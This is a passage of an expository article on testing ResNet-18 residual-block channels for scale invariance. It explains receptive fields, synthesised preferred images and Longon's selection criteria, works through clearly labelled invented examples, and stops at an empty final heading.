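# Testing convolutional network channels for scale invariance with synthesised preferred images

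## Scale invariance, convolutional channels and synthesised preferred images

An image classifier assigns a photograph a category, such as "goldfish". The same fish may fill one photograph and take up only a corner of another, so a useful classifier has to output the same category over a range of sizes. A response is scale invariant if it stays the same, or nearly so, when a feature of the image grows or shrinks. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for this property inside the network as well as in its final output.

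ResNet-18 is an image classifier with about 11.7 million learned parameters. Channel 178 of its block 3.1, fairly late in the network, responds to slanted cylinders. The channel's response is the sum of two parts, one strongest for a thin cylinder and the other for a thick one, and the total is similar for both. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, takes this as a sign of scale invariance. The evidence comes largely from synthetic pictures. Longon uses an optimisation procedure to generate the picture that most strongly activates each part, then enlarges one of these pictures and measures the responses again. ("Cylinder" is Longon's description of what the pictures look like.) To judge this interpretation, we need to know exactly what a channel computes and what it means to change the size of something in a grid of pixels.

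### Channels and units

A colour image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer compares small patches of that grid with a filter, a small grid of weights that the network learned in training. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. For an image f with one number per pixel and a filter ψ, the output at position s is

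(f ⋆ ψ)(s) = Σₓ f(x) ψ(x − s),

where x runs over the pixel positions. Worrall and Welling (2019), in *Deep Scale-spaces*, describe this as the collection of comparisons between the image and every shifted copy of the filter. The sum tends to be large where the patch resembles the filter.

A channel is the grid of outputs from one filter, which many papers call a feature map. A unit is the channel's response at one position, and the centre unit is the one in the middle. All the units in a channel use the same weights, so they detect the same pattern in different places.

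ResNet-18's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels. The next layer takes these as its input image, with 64 numbers at each position instead of three, and later layers work the same way. In block 3.1, a filter three positions wide and three high spans 256 channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 weights, too many for anyone to tell what it detects by looking at them. Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a).

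### Invariance and equivariance

Let f be the map from images to responses, g a transformation such as a shift or a rotation, and gx the transformed version of image x. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, give the standard definitions. The map is equivariant if

f(gx) = g f(x),

meaning that transforming the image has the same effect as transforming the responses. It is invariant if the responses do not change at all:

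f(gx) = f(x).

Invariance is thus the special case of equivariance in which g does nothing to the output. The g on the right-hand side can differ from the g on the left. *DISCO* (2021), a paper on scale-equivariant convolutions, writes a separate transformation for the output and requires only that one exists. For example, enlarging a picture might move activity from one channel to another in a predictable way, which would count as equivariance to scale.

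Convolution is equivariant to shifts by construction. In block 3.1, neighbouring units sit 16 pixels apart, so if the picture moves 16 pixels to the right, the whole map moves one position to the right, apart from effects at the edges. No single unit is invariant, because the pattern has moved from one unit to its neighbour, but the largest value in the map stays about the same.

The same is not true of size. A filter has a fixed width, so one that matches a given cylinder won't match a cylinder twice as thick at any position. If the network can handle both thicknesses, it must have learned to do so in training. Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues point out in *Beyond neural predictivity* that convolutional networks in general have no built-in circuit for combining sizes and must learn any tolerance to size from data.

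Kvinge and colleagues also prove that if the early part of a network is exactly invariant, the whole network is too, because the later part receives identical input. The whole can also be invariant when neither part is. The first result is of limited use for single channels, because later layers take all 256 channels of block 3.1 as input, and one invariant channel does not make the output invariant. A size-tolerant classifier also doesn't have to contain any size-tolerant channel.

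### Changing the size of a pixel image

*DISCO* defines scaling a signal f(t) by a factor s > 0 as producing the new signal f(t/s), where t is position. Scaling a continuous picture is reversible, so doubling its size and then halving it restores the original. This does not hold for a grid of pixels. If someone shrinks a photograph by keeping every eighth pixel, fine detail that the small image has no room for appears as false patterns, known as aliasing. The remedy is to blur the photograph first, which removes detail. Worrall and Welling conclude that downsizing has no inverse, and that enlarging is not even well defined because it requires making up detail that the small image lacks.

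The scalings of a pixel image form a semigroup, a set of operations that can be applied one after another but need not have inverses. Worrall and Welling therefore build their theory on shrinking alone, as does *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022). Kvinge and colleagues state their definitions for a group, in which every operation has an inverse.

Resizing also changes what the frame contains. ResNet-18's standard input is 224 pixels square. Doubling the size of the contents keeps only the central 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture, and halving it leaves three quarters of the frame to be filled with something else. In an earlier version of the same study, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2024) used both operations and acknowledged that the shrinking was not a true inverse of the zooming. A unit's response can therefore change after a resize because the feature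 has a new size, because the picture is blurrier, or because something has left or entered the frame. A test on pixel images can only approximate the condition f(gx) = f(x).

An object's physical size, its distance from the camera and its size in the image are separate quantities. A mug's image is about twice as many pixels wide if the mug is twice as large or if the camera is half as far away. The network receives only the pixels, so the two cases look much the same for a single object, and Longon's 2025 paper counts changes "from depth or size" together. Vision scientists measure image size as the angle an object takes up at the eye. Rodríguez and colleagues convert at 26 pixels per degree, so characters of half a degree, two degrees and five degrees are 13, 52 and 130 pixels in size.

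For ResNet-18, the scale of a feature is the number of input pixels that it spans. With the standard preparation, this doesn't depend on the resolution of the original file. The *resnet18* page of PyTorch, the software library that distributes the network, describes resizing each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cropping out the middle 224. A mug that spans half the shorter side of the photograph ends up about 128 pixels across whether the camera recorded one megapixel or twelve.

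### The residual blocks of ResNet-18

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed the ResNet family to solve a training problem. They had found that an ordinary 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, even on its own training images. Their solution was to have each group of layers compute a correction to its input instead of a replacement for it:

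y = F(x) + x.

Here x is the block's input, F(x) is what the block's layers compute, and the skip connection is the path that carries x around those layers. Adding skip connections reduced the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 28.5 to 25.0 per cent. Interpretability researchers call the resulting chain of running sums the residual stream.

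In ResNet-18, F consists of a convolution, batch normalisation, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second batch normalisation. The addition comes next, and another ReLU follows it. Longon's 2025 paper has names for the three values that matter. In is the value that the skip connection carries, Pre is the value that the block has computed just before the sum, and Post is the result. For channel c,

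Post_c = ReLU(In_c + Pre_c).

The network adds In and Pre separately at each channel and position, so channel 178 of In is added only to channel 178 of Pre. There is no ReLU between the last batch normalisation and the sum, so Pre can be negative and reduce the value from In.

The network has four stages of two blocks each. Blocks are numbered from zero within each stage, so block 3.1 is the second block of the third stage. He and colleagues call that stage conv4_x because they also number the opening convolution. From one stage to the next, the feature map halves in width and height and the number of channels doubles.

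Longon calls five of the eight blocks simple blocks: 1.0, 1.1, 2.1, 3.1 and 4.1. Their In is the output of the preceding stage, which has already been through a ReLU and so is never negative. Blocks 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 are downsampling blocks. Their first convolution moves two positions at a time (a stride of 2) and doubles the number of channels. The old values no longer fit the new grid, so the skip connection needs its own convolution, one position wide, and its own batch normalisation. For channel 15 of block 2.0, In is therefore a weighted mixture of all 64 earlier channels and can be negative.

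Longon used PyTorch's ready-made weights, with which the network's top answer is right for 69.8 per cent of ImageNet's validation images.

### How much of the image a unit can see

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width from two numbers per layer: the filter width k and the stride s. For a chain of L layers,

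r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁).

The product in brackets is the spacing, in input pixels, between neighbouring units of the layer's input. A filter of width k spans k − 1 of these gaps, so it widens the receptive field by k − 1 times the spacing. Batch normalisation, ReLU and addition each work on one position at a time, so they don't widen the field. Where several paths lead to the same unit, as in a residual network, the path with the widest field determines the unit's field.

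PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* supplies the widths and strides, and the sum is then easy to do by hand:

- The first convolution is 7 pixels wide, which gives a field of 7. Its stride of 2 puts neighbouring units 2 pixels apart.
- A max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 patch, adds 2 × 2 and brings the field to 11. It also has a stride of 2, so the spacing is now 4.
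- Stage 1 has four convolutions of width 3, and each adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels. The field is 27 after block 1.0 and 43 after block 1.1.
- The first convolution of stage 2 still works on units 4 pixels apart and adds 8, for a total of 51. After it the spacing is 8 and each convolution adds 16: 67 pixels after block 2.0 and 99 after block 2.1.
- Stage 3 begins with 16 more (115), and then each convolution adds 32: 147 after block 3.0 and 211 after block 3.1.
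- Stage 4 begins with 32 more (243), and then each convolution adds 64: 307 after block 4.0 and 435 after block 4.1.

Rodríguez and colleagues list the same receptive field sizes of 43, 99 and 211 for the first three stages, and cap the fourth at 224 because the image is only 224 pixels wide. In a simple block, In has the same receptive field as the preceding output. In a downsampling block, the skip connection's convolution is one position wide, so it leaves the receptive field unchanged.

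| Block | Map size | Channels | In's field (pixels) | Pre's field (pixels) | Pre ÷ In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 11 | 27 | 2.45 |
| 1.1 | 56 × 56 | 64 | 27 | 43 | 1.59 |
| 2.0 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 43 | 67 | 1.56 |
| 2.1 | 28 × 28 | 128 | 67 | 99 | 1.48 |
| 3.0 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 99 | 147 | 1.48 |
| 3.1 | 14 × 14 | 256 | 147 | 211 | 1.44 |
| 4.0 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 211 | 307 | 1.45 |
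| 4.1 | 7 × 7 | 512 | 307 | 435 | 1.42 |

In blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, Pre's receptive field is about 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as In's, which is why Longon expects In to hold the small version of a feature and Pre the large one. In block 4.1 both fields are wider than the whole image, so this argument no longer holds.

Even in the earlier blocks, the calculated field width is only an upper limit on the region that can influence a unit. A unit with a 211-pixel field may well respond to a dot 10 pixels across. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the region with real influence on a unit has a bell-shaped profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. Araujo and colleagues explain that this is because a pixel near the middle reaches the unit by many more paths than a pixel at the edge. The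 difference in field width therefore makes it a sensible guess that a channel responds best to a smaller pattern at In and a larger one at Pre, but this still needs checking for each channel. The ratios of Pre's field width to In's are also smaller than the factor of two by which Longon enlarges images. A pattern that filled the whole of In's field in block 3.1 would measure 294 pixels at double size and overflow Pre's field.

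### Building invariance out of copies

A network with no built-in treatment of size could still come to tolerate changes in it. The usual explanation is that the network combines the responses of several units that detect the same feature at different sizes, which can be called scaled copies. As the feature grows, activity moves from one copy to the next while the combined response holds steady. Kvinge and colleagues describe the general form of this method, equivariant layers followed by pooling, and name the ordinary convolutional network as its most famous example, which applies the method to position instead of size.

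HMAX, a model of the visual cortex by Riesenhuber and Poggio, is designed to tolerate changes in size. It alternates stages that match patterns with stages that pool over similarly tuned units at neighbouring positions and sizes. The modernised HMAX of Rodríguez and colleagues gets its scaled copies by running filters over several resized versions of the picture, each about 1.19 times as large as the last. ResNet-18 has no such built-in arrangement, so any scaled copies in it are a product of training. Longon notes that earlier researchers had found that training produced such copies in another classifier, InceptionV1.

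HMAX's original pooling rule takes the maximum, whereas a residual block takes a sum. Suppose that each of two copies has a response of 1 at its best size, and that the response falls off as a bell curve of width σ as the size (measured on a logarithmic scale) moves away from the best one. If the two best sizes are 2σ apart, the sum is nearly flat between them, with a value of 1.14 at either best size and 1.21 halfway, while the maximum falls from 1 at either best size to 0.61 halfway. If they are more than 2σ apart, the sum also dips in the middle. With either rule, the response falls off beyond the two best sizes, so a single pair of copies can give tolerance over only a limited range.

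The sum has its own weakness, because a picture containing the feature at both sizes gets roughly double the response. In a residual block, the sign of Pre also matters. If Pre is near zero for the thin cylinder, In's response passes through intact and the block acts roughly like an OR gate, a comparison made in Longon's 2024 paper. If Pre is strongly negative for the thin cylinder, it cancels In, and Post responds only to the thick one. Having a small copy at In and a large copy at Pre is therefore not enough, because each must also stay near zero for the other's feature.

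### Synthesising a preferred image

Finding scaled copies requires a way to tell what a unit detects. One way is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate the unit most, but photographs contain many things at once, and it may be unclear which of them the unit is responding to. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends synthesising an image by optimisation, because this separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation in the literature, or more plainly a preferred image.

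The procedure starts from an image x of random noise. The network computes the activation a(x) of the chosen unit, and calculus gives the gradient: for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the activation, and by how much. The program takes a small step that way and repeats:

x ← x + η ∇a(x),

where η sets the size of the step. This is ordinary network training turned around, with the weights fixed and the image changing. It needs a gradient to follow, so it stalls if it starts on a unit that a ReLU has set to zero. Longon's remedy is to optimise the value just before the ReLU.

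In this bare form, the procedure produces fine, meaningless patterns, close to static, that the network nonetheless responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues relate them to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. They suspect that strides and pooling are partly responsible, since these create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The remedy is regularisation, which adds constraints that favour natural-looking images. One effective method is to disturb the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive the disturbance can build up. In their settings, before each of 2,560 steps, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels (the "jitter"), rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. It also adjusts the image through its spatial frequencies instead of pixel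 by pixel, which further suppresses the fine patterns.

Random rescaling during synthesis selects for preferred images that already tolerate slight changes in size. But the rescaling is only five per cent, so it cannot explain a response that persists when the image is doubled in size.

The optimisation can target one unit or a whole channel. When it targets a channel, every position contributes to the score, so the pattern may appear many times, anywhere in the image. Targeting the centre unit restricts the score to that unit's receptive field, and the pattern has to form there. Doubling the size of an image about its centre moves a detail from 40 pixels away to 80, and only a pattern at the centre grows without moving. The centre unit is therefore the natural choice for testing scale, and Longon uses it. However, jitter then works against the objective. A shift of 16 pixels is more than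 a third of the 43-pixel field in block 1.1, and Longon turns jitter down or off in the early blocks.

A preferred image is a single point at which the activation is high, so it can mislead about what else the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues give an example from InceptionV1, in which one unit's preferred image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. When they optimised several images together, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Likewise, a channel that responds equally to thin and thick cylinders may yield a preferred image of only one of them, depending on where the optimisation ends up.

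Two units can have the same preferred image but differ in how well they tolerate changes in scale. For example, both might prefer the same image of a thin cylinder, but one stops responding when the cylinder grows by a fifth, while the other keeps responding up to double the size. The optimisation finds the same peak for both units but doesn't measure how steeply the response drops on either side of it. To learn which changes a unit ignores, researchers have to change the image and measure the response again. Even a constant response is ambiguous, because a unit that barely reacts to anything would also give one.

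## How preferred images are used to select scale-invariant channels in ResNet-18

Longon's procedure starts from a guess about how channels in a residual block could become tolerant to size. For a given channel, In would carry a small version of a feature, Pre would compute a large version of it, and Post, as their sum, would respond to both.

Because In and Pre have different receptive fields, Longon assumes that the small copy is at In and the large one at Pre, so the test detects only one way of building size tolerance. A channel with the large copy at In and the small one at Pre would probably fail, even if its sum were just as steady. A channel that was already tolerant when it entered the block might also fail, because the test would find no large copy at Pre.

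The test has two versions. The 2024 version has three criteria. The 2025 version, which Longon presented at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, keeps two of them and is easier to start with.

### Making the images

For each channel, Longon synthesises a preferred image for each of In, Pre and Post (X_In, X_Pre and X_Post), with the optimisation targeting the centre unit. Longon then feeds the images back into the network and records the activations. For example, Pre(X_In) is the value of Pre at the centre unit when the input is In's preferred image. The criteria use only X_In and X_Pre, and X_Post is for people to look at.

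Lucent, a software library that applies Olah and colleagues' method to PyTorch networks, synthesises the preferred images. According to its documentation, Lucent uses the middle unit as the centre of a map with an odd width. Most of ResNet-18's maps are 56, 28 or 14 units wide, so they have four middle units, and Lucent uses the bottom right one.

The choice of unit affects a test that enlarges images about their centre. According to the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the chosen unit in each of the first three stages has its receptive field centred at pixel 112, counting from zero. That is half a pixel from the middle of the image, so a pattern there hardly moves when the image is enlarged. In the last stage, the receptive field of the middle unit of the 7-by-7 map is centred at pixel 96, and enlarging the image moves its pattern about 15 pixels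 further from the middle.

Longon changes one setting of the original recipe, the jitter (the random shift before each optimisation step). Images made with strong jitter did not reliably produce a high activation at the centre unit. The criteria compare activation values, so a badly optimised image could change the outcome. Longon uses no jitter in blocks 1.1 and 2.0, up to 4 pixels for Pre in block 2.1 and for all of block 3.0, and the usual 16 pixels elsewhere. The second shift in each step is always half the first. Less jitter makes the images harder to interpret, but Longon accepts this to get more accurate activations.

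The optimisation would also stall wherever the block's final ReLU outputs zero, so Longon optimises the value just before the ReLU. To access that value, Longon inserts an identity layer between the sum and the ReLU, which passes its input through unchanged and so doesn't affect the network's output. Longon leaves out block 1.0 because its In comes straight from a max-pooling layer and often has a gradient of zero. The seven remaining blocks, 1.1 to 4.1, have 1,856 channels in total.

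### The zoom

The zoom S crops an image to its central 112 by 112 pixels and stretches the crop back to 224 by 224 using bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones. This doubles the width and height of everything in the crop and blurs it slightly.

The crop removes more of the pattern in later blocks. The pattern forms inside In's receptive field, which is at most 99 pixels wide in blocks 1.1 to 3.0, so the crop keeps all of it in those blocks. In block 3.1, the field is 147 pixels wide and loses 17 or 18 pixels on each side. This loss is probably minor, since pixels near the edge of a field have little influence. In's field is 211 pixels wide in block 4.0 and wider than the whole image in block 4.1, so the zoom can cut away much of what the unit was responding to.

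### The two criteria of 2025

The first criterion checks whether enlarging In's preferred image makes it a better image for Pre:

ReLU(Pre(X_In)) < Pre(S(X_In)).

If In detects a thin cylinder and Pre a thick one, Pre should respond weakly to X_In. Doubling the image's size turns the thin cylinder into a thick one, so Pre's response should increase. If the two detect unrelated things, such as cylinders and fur, there is no particular reason to expect Pre to respond more strongly to a larger cylinder.

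The ReLU on the left-hand side stops a channel from passing when Pre merely becomes less negative. A negative Pre means that something in the image is suppressing it. If Pre rises from −3 for X_In to −1 for the enlarged version, this is only because the zoom has damaged whatever was suppressing it, for example by blurring it or pushing it out of the frame. The comparison becomes 0 < −1, which is false, so the channel fails. A channel can pass only if Pre is positive for the enlarged image and higher, by any amount, than it was for X_In.

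The second criterion concerns the sum:

2/3 < Post(X_In) / Post(X_Pre) < 3/2.

Post must respond about equally to In's preferred image and Pre's preferred image. The ratio of the two responses must be between 2/3 and 3/2, so the larger must be less than 1.5 times the smaller. Longon describes this as invariance "with some tolerance".

The first criterion checks for a size relation between the two features but doesn't involve Post. The second checks that both features reach Post, whatever those features are. The second criterion uses both images at their original size, so the test resizes images only in the first criterion, where it measures Pre.

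### Three invented channels

The numbers below are invented to show how the criteria work. All three channels have the same In, whose preferred image is a thin cylinder. The preferred image of Pre is a thick cylinder in channels A and B, and fur in channel C.

| Measurement | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In(X_In) | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pre(X_In) | −1.0 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| **Post(X_In)** | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
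| In(X_Pre) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pre(X_Pre) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| **Post(X_Pre)** | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Pre(S(X_In)) | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| First criterion | 0 < 3.0: pass | 0 < 3.0: pass | 0.5 < −2.0: fail |
| Second criterion | 5.0 / 6.0 = 0.83: pass | 2.0 / 6.0 = 0.33: fail | 6.5 / 6.0 = 1.08: pass |

Channel A passes both tests. Pre's response to the thin cylinder is slightly negative. Doubling the cylinder's thickness raises it to 3.0, a little over half of Pre's response to its own preferred image. Post's response is 5.0 for the thin cylinder and 6.0 for the thick one.

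Channel B has the same pair of sizes, but its Pre is strongly negative for the thin cylinder and cancels most of In. Post therefore responds three times as strongly to the thick cylinder, so the channel fails the second criterion. With these numbers, the suppression becomes too strong when Pre(X_In) falls below −2, since 6 − 2 = 4 and 4/6 is the lower limit.

Channel C has the most even sum of the three but still fails, because its Post responds to thin cylinders and to fur, which are not the same pattern at different scales.

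### The mix ratio

The fraction in the second criterion has a history of its own. Longon's 2024 paper calls it the mix ratio,

M = Post(X_In) / Post(X_Pre),

and uses it first of all to describe what a block does to each channel, whether or not size is involved. With a high M, Post responds mainly to the feature that was already at In, and the block has let that feature skip past its own layers. With a low M, the block has overwritten the old feature with a new one. With M close to 1, Post responds to either feature. Among the invented channels, B is closer to an overwrite, while A and C are mixes.

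Dividing by a number close to zero can make M very large, so Longon caps it at 5. Channels with a negative Pre also get a value of 5 and count as skips.

The blocks differ widely in their mix ratios. Overwriting dominates in all the downsampling blocks (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0). The simple blocks have a more even spread, apart from block 4.1, where every channel has a mix ratio below 0.25. Longon takes examples from block 1.1, where channel 25 is a skip, channel 38 an overwrite and channel 19 a mix.

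Longon also examined how a block overwrites a feature. One possible mechanism is suppression, as in channel B, where the image that excites In pushes Pre below zero. Many real channels have a negative Pre(X_In), and in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 the values are significantly lower among channels with M below 1 than among those with M above 1. But many skip channels also have negative values, which doesn't fit well with the idea that negative values erase a feature.

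In a second check, Longon calculated each channel's rank correlation between In and Pre across all the ImageNet validation photographs for which In was positive. If Pre cancels In, Pre should fall as In rises, so overwrite channels should have more negative correlations than skip channels. This held in block 3.1 but not in blocks 1.1 or 2.1. Longon considers the results too mixed to be conclusive and identifies weight size, which is smaller in channels with a high mix ratio, as another possible factor.

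The test for scale invariance needs the mix ratio, but the mix ratio alone is weak evidence. In 2024, channels 42, 9 and 78 had the mix ratios closest to 1 in block 2.0, but none of them passed in 2025. Like the invented channel C, they may combine two unrelated features.

### The third criterion and the scale metric

The 2024 version also runs the comparison in the opposite direction. If Pre's preferred image shows a thick cylinder, shrinking it should make it a better image for In:

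ReLU(In(X_Pre)) < In(S⁻¹(X_Pre)).

The operation S⁻¹ shrinks the image to 112 by 112 pixels and centres it in a 224-by-224 frame. It fills the 56-pixel border on each side by reflection padding, which mirrors the image at its edges. In blocks 1.1 to 3.0, the centre unit's receptive field is narrower than the shrunken image, so the border does not affect that unit. In block 3.1, the receptive field extends 17 or 18 pixels into the border on each side.

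This addition is useful because a channel could meet the first criterion by accident. Enlarging an image also softens its edges, among other effects, and Pre might respond to one of these instead of to the size. Shrinking has different side effects, such as sharpening gradual changes and bringing material from the outer part of the frame towards the middle. A channel that responds as predicted to both enlarging and shrinking is therefore a better candidate than one that does so for only one of them. The 2025 version drops the third criterion, so it is easier to pass.

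For the channels that pass, Longon's 2024 paper then calculates a scale metric:

SM = [Pre(S(X_In)) − ReLU(Pre(X_In))] / Pre(X_Pre) + [In(S⁻¹(X_Pre)) − ReLU(In(X_Pre))] / In(X_In).

The first numerator is how much the zoom increases Pre's response. Dividing it by Pre(X_Pre), Pre's response to its own preferred image, expresses the increase as a fraction of roughly the highest response Pre can give. This is necessary for ranking channels because an increase of 3 is large in a channel that peaks at 5.5 but negligible in one that peaks at 100. The second term does the same for In and the shrunken image.

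The invented channel A needs one more number to complete the calculation. If In is 2.5 for the shrunken version of X_Pre, then

SM = (3.0 − 0) / 5.5 + (2.5 − 0.5) / 6.0 = 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88.

If resizing turned each preferred image into a perfect substitute for the other, both terms would be close to 1 and the metric close to 2. The metric is higher when the resized features match more closely, but it does not include Post, so two channels can have the same score and differ in how evenly their sums respond.

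### Repeating the test with photographs

Synthetic images don't look much like the photographs that the network learned from, and the optimisation can produce a different image each time. In the 2024 paper, Longon therefore applied the three criteria again using photographs. This version replaces X_In with the nine ImageNet validation images that most strongly activate In's centre unit, and replaces Pre's image in the same way. Each activation in the formulas becomes an average over nine images. The zoom and the shrinking work as before.

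The photographs for a given unit are the same on every run, so this version doesn't depend on random noise. But they contain more than the feature itself. If a unit's nine photographs show thin railings, for instance, they may also show a lot of sky and grass, which the zoom enlarges too. Averaging over the nine photographs reduces the influence of any one background.

The 2024 paper lists the channels that passed both versions:

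- Block 1.1: channel 19.
- Block 2.0: channels 3, 7, 15 and 53.
- Block 2.1: channels 5, 13, 21, 36, 52, 58, 60, 93 and 108.
- Block 3.1: channels 22, 25, 29, 113, 154, 178, 200, 204 and 215.

These 23 channels have met six conditions each, three with synthetic images and three with photographs.

### How many channels pass

In 2025, with two criteria and synthetic images only, 77 channels passed. The table sets them beside the stricter list from 2024.

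| Block | Type | Channels | Passed in 2025 | Share | Passed both versions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | simple | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 1 |
| 2.0 | downsampling | 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 4 |
| 2.1 | simple | 128 | 23 | 18.0% | 9 |
| 3.0 | downsampling | 256 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3.1 | simple | 256 | 46 | 18.0% | 9 |
| 4.0 | downsampling | 512 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4.1 | simple | 512 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **All** | | **1,856** | **77** | **4.1%** | **23** |

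In 2025, 75 of the 448 channels in the simple blocks 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 passed, or about one in six, compared with only 2 of the 896 channels in the three downsampling blocks. This difference is expected from the mix ratios, because a block that overwrites most of its channels has few sums that respond to both features.

Longon warns that the results may vary because the synthesis is partly random, and comparing the two lists shows that they do. The 2024 test included both of the 2025 criteria, with the same formulas and zoom, so a channel that passed in 2024 should also pass in 2025 unless its preferred images came out differently. But in block 2.0, channels 3, 7 and 15 passed all six conditions in 2024 and are missing from the 2025 list for that block, which consists of channels 50 and 53. In block 1.1, channel 25 was the 2024 paper's example of a skip, yet it passed the 2025 test, which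 required a mix ratio below 1.5.

Block 3.1 gives more consistent results. At least six of the nine channels that passed in 2024 (29, 113, 178, 200, 204 and 215) passed again. The number of channels that pass in a block is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a fixed property of the network, and the channels that passed in both years are the safest examples.

### What the selected channels respond to

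Longon presents each channel as a grid with a column each for In, Pre and Post. The top row shows the centre unit's preferred images, which are the ones the criteria use. The middle row shows images optimised for the whole channel, and the bottom row shows the nine photographs that most activate the centre unit. A reader can compare the In and Pre columns to judge whether they show the same thing at two sizes.

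Block 3.1 has the clearest cases:

- Channels 113 and 178 both respond to slanted cylinders, thinner at In and thicker at Pre. Channel 29 belongs to the same group.
- Channel 80 responds to a spotted texture, with smaller spots at In and larger ones at Pre.
- Channel 215 responds to what Longon calls a complex curve, again in a smaller and a larger version.

Channels 113, 178 and 215 also passed with photographs in 2024, but channel 80 isn't listed among those that did. Enlarging a texture is slightly different from enlarging a cylinder, because zooming in on a field of spots makes each spot bigger and leaves fewer in view. A unit could therefore be responding to the size of the spots or to how densely they are packed.

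The features are simpler in the earlier blocks. Among the channels with the highest scale metrics, Longon (2024) mentions channel 15 of block 2.0 (small and large black dots) and channel 108 of block 2.1 (patterns of straight lines and right angles). Longon finds the examples from block 1.1 less obvious, and two of them, channels 19 and 46, have relatively low scale metrics. But channel 19 is the only one in its block that passed with both synthetic images and photographs.

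All of these descriptions depend on somebody looking at the pictures, and Longon says that the impression is subjective. The photographs in the bottom row provide a check that doesn't require naming the feature. For the channels in the 2025 paper, In and Pre have no top-nine photographs in common. Post's top nine often include photographs from both of those sets and some from neither.

The lack of overlap between In and Pre means that they respond most strongly to different things, as expected if one responds most to small versions and the other to large ones. The mixture at Post means that both have some influence on the sum. The new photographs also fit the hypothesis. A cylinder of intermediate thickness might be too thick for In's top images and too thin for Pre's, yet get a moderate response from each, and these could add up to a high total. A photograph with both a thin and a thick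 cylinder near its centre could also produce a high total.

The same pattern would appear if In and Pre preferred two unrelated features, as in the invented channel C, so only the zoom can provide evidence that the features are related by size. Longon's 2025 paper leaves further tests with photographs to future work.

### Why three blocks have none

None of the 1,280 channels in blocks 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1 (out of 1,856 in total) passed in either year, probably because of their mix ratios. Overwriting dominates blocks 3.0 and 4.0. In block 4.1, every mix ratio is below 0.25, and the second criterion requires two thirds, so the whole block would be excluded even if every channel had a perfect pair of sizes.

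Longon tested this explanation in 2024 by dropping the mix-ratio criterion and keeping the other two. Only a few channels in blocks 4.0 and 4.1 then passed. Most channels in these blocks therefore also fail the resizing criteria, so their uneven sums are not the main reason they fail the selection.

Longon suggests that the receptive fields in these blocks are close to the size of the image, which restricts a feature to one size. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) treats the receptive field as an upper bound on the size of the features that a layer can extract. When a unit's field is wider than the image, the image size is the tighter limit. A feature that spans 150 pixels would span 300 at double size and wouldn't fit in a 224-pixel image, so the network has had no opportunity to learn a copy that large.

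The test also works less well here, because zooming in on a pattern that fills most of the frame leaves only an enlarged fragment of it. If In's preferred image is a whole dog's head, the zoomed image may show only an eye and part of the muzzle. Pre may not respond to that, even if it would respond to a somewhat larger head. Finding no passing channels in blocks 4.0 and 4.1 is therefore weak evidence that no channel there tolerates changes in size. A smaller enlargement, such as 20 per cent, would be a fairer test of features this large.

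In block 4.1, Longon examined the channels with mix ratios closest to 1 and found that the features at In and Pre had largely converged, which would make In redundant. If both respond most strongly to the same feature at the same size, their sum can't combine different sizes.

Image size can't explain why block 3.0 lacks scale-invariant channels, because its receptive fields are 99 and 147 pixels wide and fit easily into the frame. When Longon dropped the mix-ratio criterion, an appreciable share of this block's channels passed, though still well below the share in neighbouring blocks. Longon concludes that the three blocks lack scale-invariant channels mainly because they lack features at two sizes. This explanation fits blocks 4.0 and 4.1 better than block 3.0, where some channels pass both resizing criteria and fail only because the sum favours one of the two features too strongly.

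## What passing the selection criteria does and does not establish

When a channel passes Longon's 2025 test, doubling the size of In's preferred image raises Pre to a positive value (the zoom criterion), and Post responds about equally to In's preferred image and to Pre's (the ratio criterion). Calling the channel scale invariant makes the more general claim that Post stays steady when its feature grows or shrinks.

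Longon (2024) wrote that the criteria "might be necessary" but are "certainly insufficient", and expected some false positives. The paper gives no example of one, but the formulas are simple enough that one can construct several with invented numbers. These examples show only what the test can't rule out, since Longon reports no such channels in ResNet-18.

### Post's response to the enlarged image

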